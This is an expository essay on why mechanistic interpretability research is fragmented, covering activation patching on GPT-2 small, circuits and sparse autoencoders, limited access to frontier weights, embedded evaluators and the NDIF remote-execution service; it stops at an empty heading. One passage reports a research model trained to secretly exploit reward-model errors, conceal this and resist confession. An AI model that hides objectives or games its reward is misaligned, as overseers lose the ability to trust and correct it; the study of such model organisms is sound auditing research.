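# Institutional Causes of Fragmentation in Research on Neural Network Mechanisms

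## What the field studies and what fragmentation means

Mechanistic interpretability, or mechanism research for short, is the branch of artificial intelligence research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computation inside it. That computation depends on the network's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers set during training. Developers choose the data and the training procedure, but they don't write the steps by which the trained network turns an input into an output, and in almost all cases nobody knows those steps. Mechanism researchers try to recover them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three stages: taking the network apart into simpler pieces, forming hypotheses about what each piece does, and testing the hypotheses. By the paper's definition, people understand a network when they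 can use their knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve a practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely.

University groups, company laboratories, non-profit organisations and independent researchers all study neural network mechanisms, but much of their work is disconnected. They analyse different networks with different software and seldom recheck one another's results. This is partly because of how institutions distribute access, money and credit, and partly because of the subject itself. Knowing what a single result in the field looks like helps to separate these causes.

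### One activation, moved from one run to another

The *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, a tutorial for the TransformerLens software library used in this field, contains a small experiment on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model like GPT-2 small, but developers of closed models do not release theirs.

A language model assigns a number, called a logit, to every possible next word in a text. The higher the logit, the more probable the word. The experiment uses two prompts. The first is "After John and Mary went to the store ...", and the sensible next word is "John". The second differs only in having "John gave" in place of "Mary gave", so the sensible next word is "Mary". The output score is the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary". The score is 4.276 on the first prompt, meaning "John" is about 72 times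 as probable as "Mary", and −2.738 on the second, meaning "Mary" is about 15 times as probable as "John".

Between input and output, GPT-2 small passes the text through twelve layers, and at each layer it holds a list of 768 numbers for every word position in the prompt. These intermediate values are its activations. The weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, while the activations change with the input. Activation patching uses that difference in three runs:

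1. Run the first prompt and save its activations.
2. Run the second prompt and note the score.
3. Run the second prompt again, but at one layer and one word position overwrite the activation with the saved one. Let the later layers compute on from there, and read off the new score.

The tutorial then converts the new score to a scale on which 0 means that the patch changed nothing and 1 means that it restored the first prompt's score in full:

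recovery = (patched score − second prompt's score) ÷ (first prompt's score − second prompt's score)

With the numbers above, a patched score of 0.769 would be a recovery of one half.

Repeating the patch at every layer and position shows where the relevant information sits. In the early layers, only the position of the changed name matters, because the prompts differ only there. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moves to the last word of the prompt, from which the network predicts what follows. A longer tutorial, TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, repeats the procedure on eight prompts with an average score of 3.55. Swapping the repeated name changes the average to −3.55, and patching the right position restores it almost exactly.

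Overwriting an activation is one kind of intervention, which means changing an activation or a weight during a run to see how the output changes. Hook points are the named places where software can read or overwrite an activation. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a browser tool that lets non-experts try patching, separates techniques that only read activations from those that intervene. Reading shows what information a network holds, while intervening shows what information it uses. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that copying an activation from the run with the wanted behaviour into the other run, as here, tests whether it is sufficient to restore that behaviour. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether it is necessary, and the two tests can give different results.

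### Circuits and features

A patch locates information but doesn't explain how the network handles it. To explain that, researchers look for a circuit, a subset of the network's parts that they claim carries out a particular behaviour. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out a circuit for the John-and-Mary task. It consists of 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, components that carry information from one word position to another. The circuit uses these heads only at particular positions, which make up 1.1% of all head-position pairs. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice. Others pass this information to the last word, where it keeps a final group, the "name movers", from copying the repeated name, so they copy the other one.

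Wang and colleagues tested the circuit for three properties: faithfulness, meaning that the circuit alone does the task as well as the whole network; completeness, meaning that it includes every part the network uses for the task; and minimality, meaning that it contains no irrelevant parts. The circuit did far better than a simpler candidate but failed the hardest versions of the tests. One complication was a set of backup heads that take over only when the experimenter switches off the regular name movers, so a part can look idle until another part is disabled.

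Heads are also awkward units of explanation. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, estimate that at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small do several unrelated jobs. Many researchers therefore work with features, directions in the space of activations that they take to stand for one concept each. To find features they train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

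activation = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + constant + error

Each d is a feature's direction and each f its strength, which is zero for nearly all features on any given input.

On the John-and-Mary task, Wang and colleagues knew that the early heads send on a signal about the position of the repeated name, but could not tell what the signal consisted of. Kissane and colleagues used this method to settle the question. They deleted the features of one layer one at a time and found three whose loss clearly lowered the score. All three respond to a repeated name that had earlier appeared before or after the word "and". They then checked this without the SAE by feeding the relevant layers activations from altered prompts. Prompts with new names and added filler, but the same order around "and", preserved 93% of the score, measured against deleting those layers' output altogether. Prompts that changed only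 "and" to "alongside" preserved 43%.

### Four symptoms of fragmentation

This sequence, from a patch to a circuit to features, is an example of cumulative work in the field. It depended on several groups choosing to study the same small public model. Fragmentation is the absence of such accumulation, and it has four symptoms: groups study different models, their results cannot be compared, nobody rechecks findings, and groups duplicate work without knowing it.

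SAE research is scattered partly because groups choose different models. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, list some of the main efforts: Anthropic's on its closed model Claude 3 Sonnet, an academic project on the Pythia models, Google DeepMind's on its own Gemma 2 family, and the independent researcher Joseph Bloom's on GPT-2 small. A feature from one project's SAE has no ready counterpart in another's, so researchers have to repeat the work to learn whether a finding carries over. Studying several models can also strengthen a finding, as when Kissane and colleagues found the same three families of features in each model they examined, which is better evidence than one model could give. The use of different models becomes a symptom of fragmentation when nobody compares the results.

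Results may differ even between studies of the same model and task. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-2 small scores the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Moghadasi and Ghaderi report 79.7% accuracy, but they require the network's first word to be the right name, so an answer beginning "the" or "them" fails. Both figures can be right because they measure different things. The two studies also use different prompts. Interventions have the same problem. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that patching results are sensitive to details of method, including the choice of output score.

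*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a more serious case. Two peer-reviewed studies, from 2023 and 2024, gave contradictory explanations of how small networks learn to combine the elements of mathematical groups. Readers had no way to choose between them until a third study, in 2025, brought both explanations into one framework. It concluded that each was partly correct, but that the two studies' methods had made them impossible to compare directly.

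Rechecking a study can mean reproducing it, which is rerunning its own code and data to get the reported numbers, or replicating it, which is testing its claim again with new code, new data or another model. Lan and colleagues say that much of the checking that does happen ends up in forum posts, social media threads and private correspondence, where newcomers are unlikely to find it, and that it brings researchers little credit. They are arguing for a new reviewing platform and offer examples rather than a count, so their paper is better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is. Newcomers are more likely to find a check of the John-and-Mary circuit, because the longer of the two tutorials described above is a quick replication of it. That replication found the circuit's broad outline but missed the backup heads.

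Moghadasi and Ghaderi's study shows what can go wrong without such checks. They looked for SAE features that separate the prompts on which GPT-2 small fails from those on which it succeeds. The strongest was about 56 times as active on the failures, and a public catalogue labelled it as relating to cryptographic keys. In fact it responded to prompts in which the object changing hands was "the keys", 93.3% of which failed. Two tests undermined the tempting explanation that the network confused the two senses of the word and lost track of the names. Removing the feature did not help (accuracy on those prompts went from 6.7% to 4.4%), and when they generated the prompts afresh with five random seeds, it was the strongest feature only once, although the failures on "the keys" persisted throughout. Had they stopped at the correlation, they would have published the explanation as a finding about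 mechanism.

Unwitting duplication is the hardest symptom to observe, because it becomes visible only when one group discovers the other. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge a researcher who had independently made related observations about the circuit, and cite another team that also found features tied to "and". This case is mild, because the overlap was known by the time they published and two independent routes to one result partly serve as replication. On a larger scale, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe how researchers in language processing and computer vision long pursued related questions, sometimes with similar techniques, as though they belonged to separate fields. They add that these communities have increasingly converged under the name of mechanistic interpretability, so the field is not only fragmenting.

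### Institutional and scientific causes

Institutional causes are those that a different arrangement of people and resources could remove. They include who has access to a model's weights, who can pay for the computers to run it, which software a group has built its experiments on, what journals and hiring committees reward, and whether a researcher's employer permits publication. Scientific causes would remain even if these were fixed. The main one is that researchers don't agree on what makes an explanation correct. Sharkey and colleagues note that neurons, heads and layers all fail as natural units for taking a network apart, and Lan and colleagues cite work suggesting that several circuits may match the same behaviour equally well. Researchers also have different goals. According to Barez and colleagues, some look for whatever makes a model safer soon, while others seek a complete causal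 account.

The two kinds of cause are hard to tell apart because they produce the same effects. Small models are widely studied, for example, but a group may use GPT-2 small because it has no access to larger ones or because it prefers a case simple enough to finish. Moghadasi and Ghaderi chose it so that the whole experiment would run on a laptop and they could read every prompt. Readers can rarely tell from a published paper what the researchers would have studied if they had been free to choose.

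The causes also reinforce each other. Without an agreed standard of explanation, reviewers have little basis for judging whether a replication succeeded, which makes replications harder to reward. And if few people replicate, the field gains little of the experience that might lead to a standard. The two studies of group operations may contradict each other because no journal or conference required a common test, or because no common test existed.

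One way to separate them is to find cases where the institutional obstacles are already low. GPT-2 small comes close because its weights are public, it runs on a laptop, and free software and ready-made SAEs exist for it. Yet the two success rates were almost twenty points apart. Part of that gap comes from a difference in purpose. Moghadasi and Ghaderi needed failures to study, and at Wang and colleagues' rate, 300 prompts would have produced about two failures. Better access would not have closed the gap, but routinely reporting both scores would have made it easy to understand.

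Not all fragmentation is bad. Lan and colleagues want common standards, but they think it was good for a new field to start without them.

### Judging whether coordination helps

Shared computing, public feature catalogues, lists of open problems and benchmarks are all meant to connect separate research. Three tests help to judge whether such an effort has succeeded.

- **Use beyond its founders.** People outside the group that built the resource should rely on it in work of their own. This is the easiest evidence to collect and the weakest, since a popular tool can spread a bad method as readily as a good one.
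- **Errors found or results made possible.** There should be a specific mistake that someone caught, or a finding that someone reached, through the shared resource and would have struggled to reach without it.
- **Duplicated work avoided.** Groups should be spared work that others have already done. Direct evidence is scarce, because an experiment that nobody ran leaves no record.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi's study can be used to try out these tests. They relied on a software library, a set of SAEs and a feature catalogue that other people had built, so all three resources pass the test of outside use. The catalogue's label pointed them towards "the keys", which counts towards the second test, though sorting the failures by object would have revealed the same pattern. They also avoided duplicating work by downloading Bloom's SAE instead of training one. Such reuse is about the closest thing to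 a countable sign of work saved. But if every group uses the same dictionary, any flaw in it affects all their results, and their agreement is weaker evidence.

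## Limited access to the weights of frontier models

Anyone can repeat the John-and-Mary experiments because the weights of GPT-2 small are public. With most frontier models, outsiders can send text and read the reply, but they cannot inspect the computation that produces it. How much this restriction fragments research depends on which experiments it prevents and whether researchers would otherwise run them.

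### Levels of access

A developer can open a model partway. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, sort the ways of working with a language model into five categories: sampling its output, fine-tuning it (training it further), inspecting its internals, modifying its internals, and having background information such as its training data. The forms of access that matter most to mechanism research run from the least revealing to the most:

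| Access | What a researcher can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Send prompts and read replies | Count how often the model picks the right name |
| Output probabilities | See how likely the model rates each next word | Measure the score for "John" against "Mary" |
| Activations, reading | Record the intermediate values | Train an SAE and look for features |
| Activations, reading and writing | Overwrite values during a run | Patch activations, delete or amplify features |
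| Weights | Do all of this on a private copy, and study or edit the weights themselves | Work out from a head's weights what it copies |
| Training data and checkpoints (copies saved during training) | Follow the model's development | Find when a circuit forms and which texts shaped it |

Output probabilities already allow part of the patching experiment. Turning logits into probabilities subtracts the same constant from the logarithm of each one, so the constant cancels in a difference:

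log p(John) − log p(Mary) = logit(John) − logit(Mary)

An outsider who sees both probabilities can therefore measure the score exactly on each of the two prompts, but cannot do the third run, which overwrites an activation. Without that run, the outsider can study the model's behaviour but not its mechanism.

Developers can grant these levels of access out of order. Some let customers fine-tune a model through an application programming interface (API) while the weights stay on the company's machines. An API could in principle also let outsiders read and overwrite activations. Bucknall and Trager recommend "research APIs" that would offer output logits, flexible fine-tuning, stable model versions, more information about training, and families of related models. Their list of core features does not include access to activations, so the proposal would have left most mechanism researchers without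 the access they need. Bucknall and Trager found that interpretability needs extensive access to internals, but they expected such access to become essential only if the methods matured.

Their evidence comes from a review of published safety research and from interviews. Researchers said they had dropped some projects for lack of access, including work on behaviours that only the most capable systems show. Published papers cannot show which projects were dropped, so the interviews are unusually direct evidence that access affects which topics researchers choose. However, the interviews are self-reports from 2023, and a researcher may blame access for a project that would have failed anyway. Interviewees also complained that without details of a model's architecture and training, they often could not explain their results.

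### The models that 184 papers studied

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) examined 184 papers from a 2024 review of interpretability research and recorded the largest open-weight model in each. As a proxy for capability, it used the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering school, university and professional subjects, on which random guessing earns about 25%. It estimated missing scores from the model's nearest neighbours in the data. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40%, although much better open-weight models had become available. Only a small group studied models that scored 70% or above.

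This is weaker evidence about closed weights than it may seem, because the count covers only open-weight models. The researchers in the 60.6% passed over stronger models they could have downloaded, so withheld weights cannot explain their choice. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that engineering and infrastructure stood in the way, which is plausible, though they were also presenting the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service built to remove those obstacles. A preference for models small enough to analyse thoroughly would produce the same pattern. Ordinary delay would too, since a paper that appeared in spring 2023 reported experiments planned before the better models existed.

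The measure is limited because all the papers come from one review, which may have favoured influential work on small models, and because some of the scores are estimates. MMLU also measures a model's knowledge, which is a poor guide to whether its mechanisms are worth studying.

The figure is now dated. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) write in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that much research still relies on small models and simplified tasks, but this is their judgement, not a new count of model sizes. Repeating the survey on papers from 2025 and 2026 would show whether researchers have moved to stronger models as these became available.

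### Testing a closed-model result on another model

Closed weights hinder research most clearly when someone wants to check a finding. In 2024 Anthropic reported that SAEs trained on its model Claude 3 Sonnet produced interpretable features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and that changing a feature's strength could steer what the model wrote. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) wanted to test both claims in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* but had no access to the model's internals. They instead used the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, and SAEs that another group had already trained on each of its 32 layers.

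The basic results held up. A feature in layer 18 labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to coffee words in English, German and Japanese. Its activation rose steadily across four sets of sentences, from unrelated ones about quantum physics to one about a cappuccino in a coffeehouse. When the researchers amplified the feature, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. When they suppressed it, the model no longer produced coffee after a description of a breakfast drink grown in Brazil.

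Other features worked less well. One in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", also responded to "coffin", apparently because it tracked the letters "coff". With that feature suppressed, the model finished a sentence about a funeral with words such as "casket". A feature labelled as being about hazards and influential experiences responded equally to exposure in photography, and one for Morocco responded to other words containing "mor". The effects of steering also depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the change and the context. Ronge and colleagues conclude that the method produces compelling demonstrations but is often too unreliable for safety-critical uses. Because they chose their examples rather than sampling features at random, their study shows that such failures are easy to find but not how common they are.

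As evidence about Claude, the failures are ambiguous, because a lot changed along with the model:

- **Dictionary size.** Anthropic's largest SAE had about 34 million features, roughly a thousand times as many as each Llama SAE. A larger dictionary has more room for separate entries for "coffee" and "coffin".
- **Layer.** Anthropic worked on the middle of its model. The "coffin" feature sits close to the output, where the network is settling on particular pieces of words, so a feature for "coff" is less surprising there. The photography case comes from layer 18, however, and this cannot excuse it.
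- **Labels.** Another language model wrote the descriptions from samples of text. The hazard feature may simply track the word "exposure", in which case the label is wrong and the feature is coherent. Ronge and colleagues raise this possibility themselves.
- **Steering rule.** Anthropic set a feature to a multiple of its highest recorded value. Ronge and colleagues describe adding a multiple of the feature's current value.

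To connect their results to Claude, researchers had to assume a weak form of universality, the idea that models with similar tasks, data and architecture develop similar features. If that assumption fails, a finding that holds for Claude may not hold for Llama.

An invented example shows how much weaker the evidence from a test can become when researchers can't run it on the original model. Suppose a test on the original model confirms a true claim 90% of the time and a false one 10% of the time. A failed test is then nine times as likely if the claim is false (0.9 ÷ 0.1). Now suppose researchers have to use a different model, and true findings carry over to it 60% of the time. The test will confirm a true claim with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58 and fail with probability 0.42. A failure is now only about twice as likely if the claim is false (0.9 ÷ 0.42).

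How much a counterexample from Llama counts against an Anthropic claim also depends on the claim's breadth. It bears directly on the claim that SAEs yield interpretable features in large models generally, but has little bearing on a claim about the features of Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic's papers contain claims of both kinds, and researchers could settle the narrower ones only with access to Claude.

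A second case began with a developer, Anthropic, whose researchers ran an "auditing game" in 2025 in which four teams investigated a model trained to have a hidden objective. The model exploited known errors in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and concealed that it was doing so. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3, an open-weight model with 70 billion weights, and released both the new model and its training data so that outsiders could examine them. The replication was not itself an outside check, since the team included a researcher from the original project and published on Anthropic's research blog.

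The rebuilt model acquired the objective. It exploited reward-model errors that the researchers had held out of the later training, and it resisted automated attempts to make it confess. But in the original study, two unusual ways of prompting the model, such as having it write the user's side of a conversation, drew out information about the objective in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples. On the Llama version, both rates fell to almost zero.

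The cause could be the model or the training procedure. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning, which needs complex software with limited open-source support, with a simpler method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. They also left out a tag that the original team placed before its training documents. Outsiders cannot change one of these at a time in the original setup to see which mattered.

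They found an SAE feature that became active wherever the model exploited an error, using an SAE trained without the special training documents. They did not run the game again, so they do not know whether the feature would have led an auditing team to the objective. Other researchers can now test this. Anthropic's *AuditBench* extends the idea to 56 released models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Releases like these let separate groups test their methods on the same models, where the correct answers are known, but they do not let anyone verify what Anthropic reported about its own closed model.

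### A narrower gap

Open-weight models have come close to the leading closed models. In April 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model was three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. DeepSeek has an interest in reporting a small gap.

Even if downloadable models trailed the frontier by a year, the claim that outsiders cannot study highly capable models would be much weaker. A researcher who wants to know how a strong model plans or recognises that it is being tested can download one that would have led the field not long before. Many of the projects that Bucknall and Trager's interviewees gave up in 2023 would no longer fail for lack of weights.

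Limited access to weights remains a partial explanation. Companies use models internally that they have not released, so the full gap may be wider than a comparison of released models suggests. Two models with equal scores may reach their answers differently, so studying an open-weight model cannot establish why Claude or GPT behaves as it does. But the studies above suggest that lack of permission is often not what limits researchers. In January 2026, Ronge and colleagues published a study of a model that Meta had released in July 2024, which they chose partly because SAEs already existed for it. Sheshadri and colleagues also relied on an SAE that a company had already trained. New weights come out every few months, but the tools for studying them come later, and the largest models need more computing power than most groups have.

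A model's weights also don't show how it was trained, but fully open models come with that information. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, released Olmo 3 in November 2025 in versions with 7 and 32 billion weights, together with its training data, code and checkpoints saved during training. A researcher who finds a feature in Olmo 3 can search the training data for the texts that produced it, or go back through the checkpoints to see when it first appeared. Researchers who can afford it could also test their explanation by retraining the model on altered data. With Llama, researchers can only guess at where a feature came from. Olmo 3 is smaller than the leading open-weight models, however, so researchers often have to choose between a more capable model and a better documented one.

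### Access by agreement

A few organisations get more access to closed models than the public does, by agreement with the developer. Until recently, this mostly meant seeing more text. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* by METR, a non-profit evaluator, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw chains of thought, the unedited text a model writes while working out an answer. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an API, again with raw chains of thought. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

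In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to embed outside evaluators in their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and named the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as further evaluators. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced four organisations with different tasks. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes much of OpenAI's post in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research set out its own conditions in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), as did Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

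| Evaluator and developer | What it may inspect | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and information, with "employee-like" access | Its conclusions, without a veto; Anthropic can require some redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Output from checkpoints of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with training and monitoring records | Its findings; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
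| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to redact confidential details, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected internal evaluations and many transcripts | Results on released models only, with possible redactions |
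| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals, through its own analysis software | Findings as the work goes on; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Only Goodfire, an interpretability company, has the stated task of analysing model internals, which it could hardly do without reading activations. OpenAI's list of resources for assessors also includes model checkpoints, which are files of weights. But METR is described as sampling the checkpoints' output, and OpenAI's protocol provides for a secure on-site environment, which suggests that assessors use the files on OpenAI's premises and do not take copies away. "Employee-like" access at Anthropic could include activations, but it need not, since an employee can use a company's internal tools without permission to handle its weights.

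Even Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access in September, and several safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell well short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors had narrow remits and could not see OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) had made the same point about standards in September.

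For mechanism research, limits on publication matter as much as limits on access. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that Anthropic cannot block METR's conclusions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this and to describe the missing evidence, which helps readers decide how far to trust the report but does not let other researchers rerun the analysis. Under similar terms, researchers could read that a circuit or feature had been found, but only the developer and its chosen evaluator could check the finding.

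When developers choose who can access their weights, they also raise questions about those researchers' independence. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, which also has Anthropic's backing. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. That work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it does little to help a university group compare its results with Goodfire's.

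### Why developers withhold weights

Developers withhold weights partly to prevent misuse. Someone who holds a model's weights can train away its safeguards, and the developer can neither see this happen nor take the weights back. Bucknall and Trager add that keeping a model behind an API slows the spread of harmful capabilities and gives governments and civil society time to prepare. Each additional copy of the weights also creates another chance for theft. Commercial interests are another reason. Anthropic says that some information about its models could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. It also described its redactions to METR's report as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

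Critics can answer the misuse argument by noting that if a comparable open-weight model will be free to download within months, withholding weights delays misuse only until then. Developers can reply that the delay is valuable because it gives defenders time to repair the systems a new model could attack. Both points are sound, and together they support delaying the release of weights more than withholding them permanently.

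The other common proposal is structured access, in which researchers work on activations remotely while the developer keeps the weights. This is a good way to prevent uncontrolled copies, but unrestricted access to activations comes close to giving users the weights. Many steps inside a network multiply a list of activations x by a table of weights W to give y = Wx. Anyone who can read exact values of x and y for enough independent inputs can solve for W. In GPT-2 small, where x often has 768 entries, 768 such inputs are enough. A developer would therefore have to limit how much each user can read, or vet the users, and both measures would bring back some of the unequal access that the scheme was meant to end.

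Orgad and colleagues point out that people often justify interpretability by the dangers of powerful frontier models, yet most researchers cannot examine these models. Access to older closed models could ease this tension. Claude 3 Sonnet dates from 2024, and anyone can now download far more capable models, so the misuse case for keeping its weights secret has become weak. The commercial case may be stronger, if its design still reveals something about its successors. But if Anthropic released the model with the SAEs trained on it, or hosted both for remote experiments, Ronge and colleagues could run their tests on the features that Anthropic originally described.

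## Shared remote access to large open models

Anyone may download Meta's Llama 3.1 models, but few research groups can run the largest one. A model runs at a useful speed only when its weights are in the memory of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic. The largest open models need more of this memory than most groups have.

### The memory a model needs

Developers commonly store each weight as a 16-bit number, which takes up two bytes. The smallest possible memory requirement is therefore

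memory = number of weights × bytes per weight

A GPU in a research cluster often has 80 GB of memory. Dividing by 80 and rounding up gives the number of GPUs:

| Weights | Memory at two bytes | GPUs at two bytes | GPUs at one byte | GPUs at half a byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 405 billion (largest Llama 3.1) | 810 GB | 11 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 25 | 13 | 7 |

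Experiments need more memory than the model's weights take up, because activations use memory too. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes a European trial of shared model access that ran on eight 48 GB GPUs. Five of these ran a model with 70 billion weights, although three could have held the weights alone at two bytes per weight. The memory left over on those five went unused because the software could not put two models on one GPU.

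Storing weights at lower precision saves a lot of memory but rounds every weight, which slightly changes the activations. Someone who only wants the model's answers may never notice, but a mechanism researcher measuring a small difference between two patched runs has to check that rounding did not cause it. Heithoff and colleagues plan to study how much lower precision distorts such experiments. The problem does not arise when the developer releases the model at low precision, as DeepSeek did with R1, because the rounded weights are the original ones.

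Researchers who can afford the GPUs for a large model still have engineering work to do. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out that when a model is spread over several machines, the researcher has to fit the experiment to the software that splits the model. Overwriting one activation in GPT-2 small takes a few lines of code, but in a split model, parts of a single activation may be on different GPUs.

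### How NDIF runs an experiment

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) keeps large open models loaded on a shared cluster and lets researchers send experiments to them. A team at Northeastern University in Boston runs it and also develops NNsight, the free software library in which researchers write the experiments. In the design that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues published, a patch like the John-and-Mary one would run on a 70-billion-weight Llama model as follows:

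1. The researcher writes the intervention in Python on a laptop. NNsight loads only an outline of the model, with the names and shapes of its parts but no weights.
2. NNsight records the operations without running them and turns them into an intervention graph, a description of each operation and of where its inputs come from.
3. NNsight sends the graph to NDIF's server, which puts it in a queue for the chosen model.
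4. The server runs the preloaded model and carries out the researcher's operations at the chosen hook points. If an activation is split across GPUs, the server gathers the parts, applies the operation and splits the result again.
5. The server sends back only the values that the researcher marked to be saved, such as the final score.

The model's own computation is also a graph. Some of its nodes are values, such as activations, and others are operations, such as layers. Arrows lead from each value to the operations that use it, and from each operation to the value it produces. The experiment is a smaller graph of the same kind, joined to the model's graph by getters and setters. A getter is an arrow from a value in the model to an operation in the experiment, so it reads an activation. A setter is an arrow from a value in the experiment to an operation in the model, so it overwrites what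 that operation receives. If V and A are the model's values and operations, and V′ and A′ the experiment's, then

getters ⊆ V × A′ and setters ⊆ V′ × A

In the patch, a getter reads the activation from the run on the first prompt, and a setter puts it into the run on the second.

The combined graph must not contain a cycle, so an edit's getter cannot read a value that depends on the operation its setter feeds. For example, a researcher cannot use a value read from layer 30 to overwrite layer 10 in the same run, because each layer would depend on the other and the server could compute neither. The researcher can still do this with two runs, reading layer 30 in the first and overwriting layer 10 in the second.

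Many researchers use the same copy of a model. In the published version, the server ran their requests one after another without reloading the weights. Combining several users' requests in a single run was planned but not yet implemented. Each intervention ends with its request, so the next user gets the original model. Anthropic's internal tool Garçon, by contrast, lets researchers run arbitrary code inside the model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues note that this makes sharing unsafe, so each Garçon user needs a separate copy.

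According to its 2026 guide for developers, NNsight no longer records operations in advance. It extracts the researcher's code and runs it as ordinary Python in a separate thread, which pauses whenever it needs an activation that the model hasn't computed yet. Instead of banning cycles, NNsight now requires code to access layers in the order the model runs them, so requesting layer 5 and then layer 2 in the same run fails because layer 2 has already finished. Researchers can also bundle several runs into a "session", which waits in the queue once and passes activations from one run to the next on the server.

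### Speed compared with a cluster and with Petals

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on 32 John-and-Mary prompts, first on a cluster machine with four 80 GB GPUs and then through NDIF. The times are in seconds:

| Model | Loading, cluster | Loading, NDIF | Patching, cluster | Patching, NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 5.99 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | 43.62 | 0.70 | 1.99 | 2.37 |

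NDIF saves time only because the model is already loaded. With the larger model, NDIF saves about 43 seconds at the start and then loses 0.38 seconds on every batch, so the cluster catches up after about 114 batches. With the smaller model, the cluster catches up after about eight. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues conclude that remote execution is faster for models with 3 billion weights or more, but their measurements support this only if loading time is included. In a second set of models, with 125 million to 66 billion weights, the patching itself was faster on the cluster at every size.

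A researcher with a suitable cluster therefore gains little speed from using NDIF for long experiments. But a group without one could not have run the 70-billion-parameter model at all, so a 0.38-second delay hardly matters to them. The timings also exclude queueing time, which can be long on both NDIF and a busy university cluster.

In Petals, an older system, volunteers each load some of a model's layers on their own machines, and a user's prompt passes from one machine to the next. To patch an activation, the user has to download it, change it locally and send it back. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues installed Petals and NDIF on the same server, with one 48 GB GPU and a connection of about 60 MB per second. The two systems took about equally long to run a model without interventions, but NDIF was much faster at patching because it changed the activations and calculated the score on the server.

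Keeping activations on the server avoids large downloads. The 70-billion-weight Llama has 80 layers, each with 8,192 activations per word position, which comes to 1.3 MB per position at two bytes each. Saving them all for 1,000 prompts of 100 words would produce about 131 GB, which would take 36 minutes to download at 60 MB per second, while the 1,000 scores would take up a few kilobytes. A researcher who needs the raw activations, for instance to train an SAE locally, loses most of this benefit. In the European trial, users waited up to 30 minutes for downloads and wanted a way to train feature dictionaries on the server.

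With Petals, researchers' code stays on their own computers, so the people who lend GPUs don't have to trust it. The timings don't capture this advantage.

### Who uses NDIF and who pays for it

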